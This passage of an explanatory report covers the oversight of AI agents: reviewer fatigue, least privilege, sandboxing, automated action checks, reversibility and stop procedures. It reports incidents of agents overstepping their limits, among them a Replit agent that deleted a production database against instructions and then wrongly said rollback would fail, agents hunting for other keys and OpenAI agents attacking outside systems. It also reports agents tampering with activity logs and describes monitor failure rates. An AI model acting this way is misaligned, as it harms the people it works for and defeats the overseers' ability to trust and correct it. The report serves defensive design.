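4. Overseeing agents therefore makes people worse at overseeing them.
5. If companies then train agents on people's approvals, the training may reward plans that a tired reviewer will wave through.

The third step combines two effects, which are supported by different evidence. One is fatigue within a session, which users have reported and which fits the decline among the company's testers. Rest should largely cure it.

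The other effect is a lasting loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues' evidence for this comes mostly from studies of people who used AI for their own work, such as one that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Few of the people studied supervised agents for months while researchers counted the errors they caught. Even in colonoscopy, where performance is well measured, lasting loss is uncertain because the Polish and Norwegian studies reached different results.

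The closest evidence they cite concerns experienced developers who oversee coding agents. The developers tended to trust the agent's plan to show what it would do, and to assume that code was correct if it passed its tests. This is evidence that the developers checked shallowly, but not that their checking had declined, since they may always have checked this way.

The fifth step is conjecture. The paper calls the feedback loop "potential" and reports no training run in which it happened. The mechanism is plausible because people tend to prefer confident, agreeable answers, but it requires a company to treat approval as a sign of good work without checking whether the approved actions were right.

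One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for someone to judge, whereas an agent asks for authority to act partway through a long plan. This difference explains why adapting to agents is harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new Claude Code users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users give it more freedom but also interrupt it somewhat more often. They may have learned where to look, or they may have become complacent and interrupt mainly when something has visibly gone wrong. The usage data can't settle which explanation is right without a count of the mistakes these users missed.

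Several of the paper's remedies don't depend on reviewers noticing their own fatigue. Employers can enforce breaks, rotate reviewers, and make sure the person who approves an agent's work doesn't profit from approving it. They can also test reviewers with planted errors, although Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could use to judge staff instead of helping them.

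### Limiting what the agent can reach

An agent can do less damage, and reviewers have less to catch, if it has only the access its current task requires. Engineers call this *least privilege*. An agent that summarises this month's invoices needs to read one folder for perhaps an hour, but it doesn't need to change the invoices or read anyone's email.

An expiry time limits the damage from a leaked key. If someone copies a key at a random moment before it expires, a one-hour key stays usable for another half hour on average, and a one-year key for another six months.

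The agent should not choose its own permissions. In one internal incident at Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, but Claude selected a role with full administrative control. The automated check caught the mismatch. A narrow key also gives little protection if the agent can reach a broader one. In another internal incident, which Anthropic describes in its earlier post, an agent hit an access error and began searching files and settings for other keys.

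A sandbox limits everything the agent runs. It has to restrict both file access and network connections, because an agent with free network access can send out any data it can read, and one with free file access can change programs that later run outside the sandbox. With both restricted, commands can run in the sandbox without approval because their effects stay inside it.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut approval prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. That figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped. The remaining prompts may be the riskier ones, because they concern actions that reach outside the sandbox.

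Fewer approval prompts should leave people less tired, but that alone won't make approval reliable, since the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Most of a sandbox's value comes from the protection it gives when nobody is checking the agent's commands.

Sandboxes take work to maintain. Every new tool needs configuring, and Anthropic says that a tool that needs access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. In another post, Anthropic says that it has put more engineering effort into containment than into any other approach, and that many of its most surprising security failures have been in containment. A sandbox also can't protect a live system when the agent's task is to change that system.

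### Separating the proposal from the permission

When an action must reach the outside world, Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that the model only propose it and that something outside the model authorise it. Under their scheme, low-risk actions can run automatically, medium-risk actions need confirmation from a person who is shown the evidence, and high-risk actions need verification through an independent channel.

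Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a design in which a second model predicts the consequences of a proposed action but has no goals of its own. If an agent proposes a software patch, the predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. Fixed rules then compare these estimates with limits people have set. Lu and Bengio report no test of this design.

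The automated check in Claude Code is a working example. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Its designers removed the explanations so that the agent could not argue for a bad action. They report that the check was worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request when it also saw the explanations and results. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over the approvals.

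Anthropic tested an early version of the check on 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents and on 52 real actions that had gone too far. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the overreaching ones. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses the company examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, it took a request to "clean up" some work as permission to run a command that permanently overwrites the work's history. The missing information is what the user wanted, so asking the user would fix this, but a better description of the command would not.

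Two other results look better than they are:

- Among sessions that the company's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, so the groups may have been doing different work, and a language model graded the harm.
- Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, tested *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models with the check switched on. Without the check, only 0.09% succeeded, so the models deserve nearly all the credit.

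The check and the agent also come from the same company and use related models, so they may share some mistakes.

### Making mistakes reversible

Designers have several ways to lengthen the recovery interval, the time in which people can still undo an agent's mistake.

*Staged changes* let the agent finish a whole piece of work on a copy, so that a person can then review all the differences together. Version control, for example, records each edit and can restore any earlier version. Mitchell and colleagues favour reviewing changes in batches because related actions are easier to understand together. If a person approves a plan instead, the harness should block any action outside it, since developers tend to assume that an agent will follow its plan.

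*Delayed deletion* hides data immediately but destroys it later. If the time people take to notice a wrong deletion is exponentially distributed with a mean of five days, they will notice too late about a quarter of the time with a seven-day delay (e^(−7/5)), and about once in 400 cases with a 30-day delay. This calculation assumes that somebody will eventually miss the data, and people may look for some records only once a year.

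*Backups* can restore data when a deletion skips the holding area, but only if the agent cannot delete them too. They belong in a separate account whose keys the agent never holds. Staff also need to practise restoring them, because otherwise they may not discover that backups have been failing for months until they need one.

*Rollback* to an earlier saved state discards every change made since then, including the legitimate ones. If a shop restores its noon backup at one o'clock, it loses an hour of orders unless it has recorded them elsewhere.

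Zhu and Cai reviewed work published through August 2026 and found that the spread of tools that let agents act was better documented than safe recovery or independent verification. Many tests run in environments that researchers can reset, so they don't measure how well an agent's mistakes can be repaired in a live system.

### What nobody can take back

Some actions affect people or systems that the agent's owner does not control:

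- The recipient of an email may have read it before the sender tries to recall it.
- A payment may need the recipient's cooperation to come back, and a fraudster won't cooperate.
- Data that has reached a public website may already exist in copies. The owner can replace a leaked password, which makes the copies useless, but cannot replace a leaked medical history.

A case from 2026 shows how an agent can take a step it cannot undo during a routine errand. Lu and Bengio, citing ABC News reports, describe an Australian who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class. He asked his agent, which ran on OpenClaw software with a Claude model, whether it could move him up. The agent discovered that the booking service did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by removing the first person on the list. The user had not asked for that and immediately told the agent to reverse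 it, but the agent could not restore the reservation.

The user had asked a question, but the agent responded by making a cancellation. A harness could have limited the agent to reading the booking page until he approved a specific change. The gym's service also lacked a basic lockout that would have blocked the cancellation no matter who requested it.

Designers can sometimes make such an action reversible for a short time. An email program can hold messages for ten minutes, and a bank can hold an unusual payment overnight. The hold helps only if someone checks the queue, and delaying an urgent message, such as a fire warning, would be harmful.

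### An agent with a production database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an American software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted the *production database*, which holds the live data that a business runs on. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

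Lemkin's instruction was only text for the model to read. The harness still held a key that allowed deletion, so the agent was not locked out. The agent then told him that a rollback would not work, but he tried one and recovered the data. An agent's account of the damage is a poor basis for deciding what to do next, because the agent may have made the mistake because it misunderstood the system. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones.

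A hypothetical online shop illustrates the effect of such a change. In the first design, the agent has full rights over the production database and a person approves each command. The agent takes 100,000 actions a year, and one in 10,000, or 10 a year, would wrongly destroy customer data. If the reviewer blocks 13.6% of those, as the testers did, 8.6 a year get through. If an automated check that misses 17% replaces the reviewer, 1.7 a year get through. The agent's database key also gives access to the backups, so the shop cannot count on them.

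The redesign changes what the agent can do:

1. It works on a copy of the database with invented customers, where it may delete anything.
2. Its key to the production database allows reading only, covers only the tables it needs and expires after an hour.
3. To change production data, it submits a script, which a separate service first runs on a fresh copy.
4. A person sees the effect in plain terms, such as "removes 40 of 52,000 customers", and approves the script as a whole.
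5. The service saves a backup in another account, then runs the script. If the script would remove more than 40 customers, the database cancels the entire change.
6. Removed records go into a holding area for 90 days.

Perhaps 250 of the agent's 100,000 actions are now requests to change production data. If one in 100 contains a serious mistake, there are 2.5 such mistakes a year. If the trial run and the reviewer together catch 60% of them, one a year still reaches production data. If the backup works 99 times in 100, the shop permanently loses data about once a century. If it works only 90 times in 100 because nobody has practised restoring it, the shop loses data about once a decade.

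These figures show where the improvement comes from, though all of them are invented except the two error rates from Claude Code. The reviewer in the redesign is better than the one in the first design but still lets through two mistakes in five. The shop can tolerate this because the agent has no key that destroys data, and because the one mistake a year that gets through can usually be reversed. That mistake still interrupts the shop while staff restore the data.

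The redesign does not cover everything. Someone who reads a customer's address through a read-only key can still leak it, so the agent's sandbox must also block outside connections. A script that changes prices by 1% removes no records and may run for weeks before anybody notices.

### How long mistakes go unnoticed

An undo period has to last longer than it takes to discover the mistake, and in 2026 some mistakes took weeks to discover. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it ended. In August, OpenAI learned that an Australian government portal had been accessed on 18 June, at least six weeks earlier.

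Lu and Bengio report that an OpenAI team noticed some unauthorised communication between agents in late May but did not recognise how serious it was. Testing continued until security monitoring set off a wider investigation on 19 July, seven or eight weeks later. The pipeline operators at Marshall also noticed signs of a problem but failed to diagnose it. Anthropic discovered that its models had entered the systems of three organisations only when it reviewed old test records.

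These were unusual security tests, so the delays may not be typical of incidents such as an office agent deleting the wrong folder. But the companies had specialist staff, and a small business would probably not detect a subtle problem sooner. A seven-day undo period would have run out before OpenAI recognised the signs from May or learned of the access in June.

Activity logs can mislead investigators. About 7% of the OpenAI agents that investigators examined had tried out, on a small scale, ways to make a log show a different command from the one they ran. Lu and Bengio therefore recommend a monitor that receives copies of an agent's actions through a one-way channel and reports to people separately, so the agent can't edit the record or learn from the monitor's response.

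Once someone does notice, stopping the model may not be enough. Commands it has already issued can keep running, a scheduled task can start the next morning, and other agents that it set to work may still hold copies of its keys. An effective stop has to:

- revoke every key the agent holds or has passed on;
- cancel its queued and scheduled commands;
- end any other agents it has started;
- keep the logs.

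Revoking the agent's keys should come first, because it works even if the agent ignores the order to stop. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority advises running the stop mechanism on a separate system that the agent cannot alter.

Stopping an agent mid-task can itself leave work half done, such as an order that the shop has charged for but not recorded. Databases avoid this by grouping related changes into a *transaction*, which either finishes completely or leaves everything as it was. A transaction doesn't normally cover both a bank and a shop, so the stop procedure should list unfinished payments for a person to sort out.

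### When a person should approve

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to stop a high-risk system, but it does not specify which of an agent's thousands of actions they should see in advance. The Singapore agency's framework for AI agents is more specific, calling for human approval of high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything else the user has marked.

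The second category is the easiest to enforce, because a harness can keep a list of commands that send, pay, publish or permanently delete. Unusual behaviour is the hardest, because it first has to be recognised as unusual. Whether an action is high-stakes often depends on context, as with the folder whose copy may have failed.

OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, followed a similar scheme when it was released in 2025. It asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. Refusal suits actions for which even careful confirmation would be too weak a safeguard. Although Anthropic argues for automated checks, it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

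The fresh testers caught few dangerous commands, so choosing the right actions to prompt for is not enough. The prompt also has to differ from the routine ones. For a deletion, it could show how many records would be lost and require the person to type the database's name, so that pressing a key out of habit would not approve it. Typing the name shows that the person knows which database the command affects, but they could still be wrong to delete it.

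Amazon's cloud division proposes giving agents more freedom in steps, and automatically reducing it after a security problem. This makes sense for reversible actions, because mistakes do little lasting harm. But a clean record is weak evidence that an agent can be trusted with irreversible actions. An agent would need to take about 3,000 harmless actions in a row before its owner could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 is harmful. At 200 actions an hour, a rate of one in 1,000 would still mean a harmful action every five hours on average.
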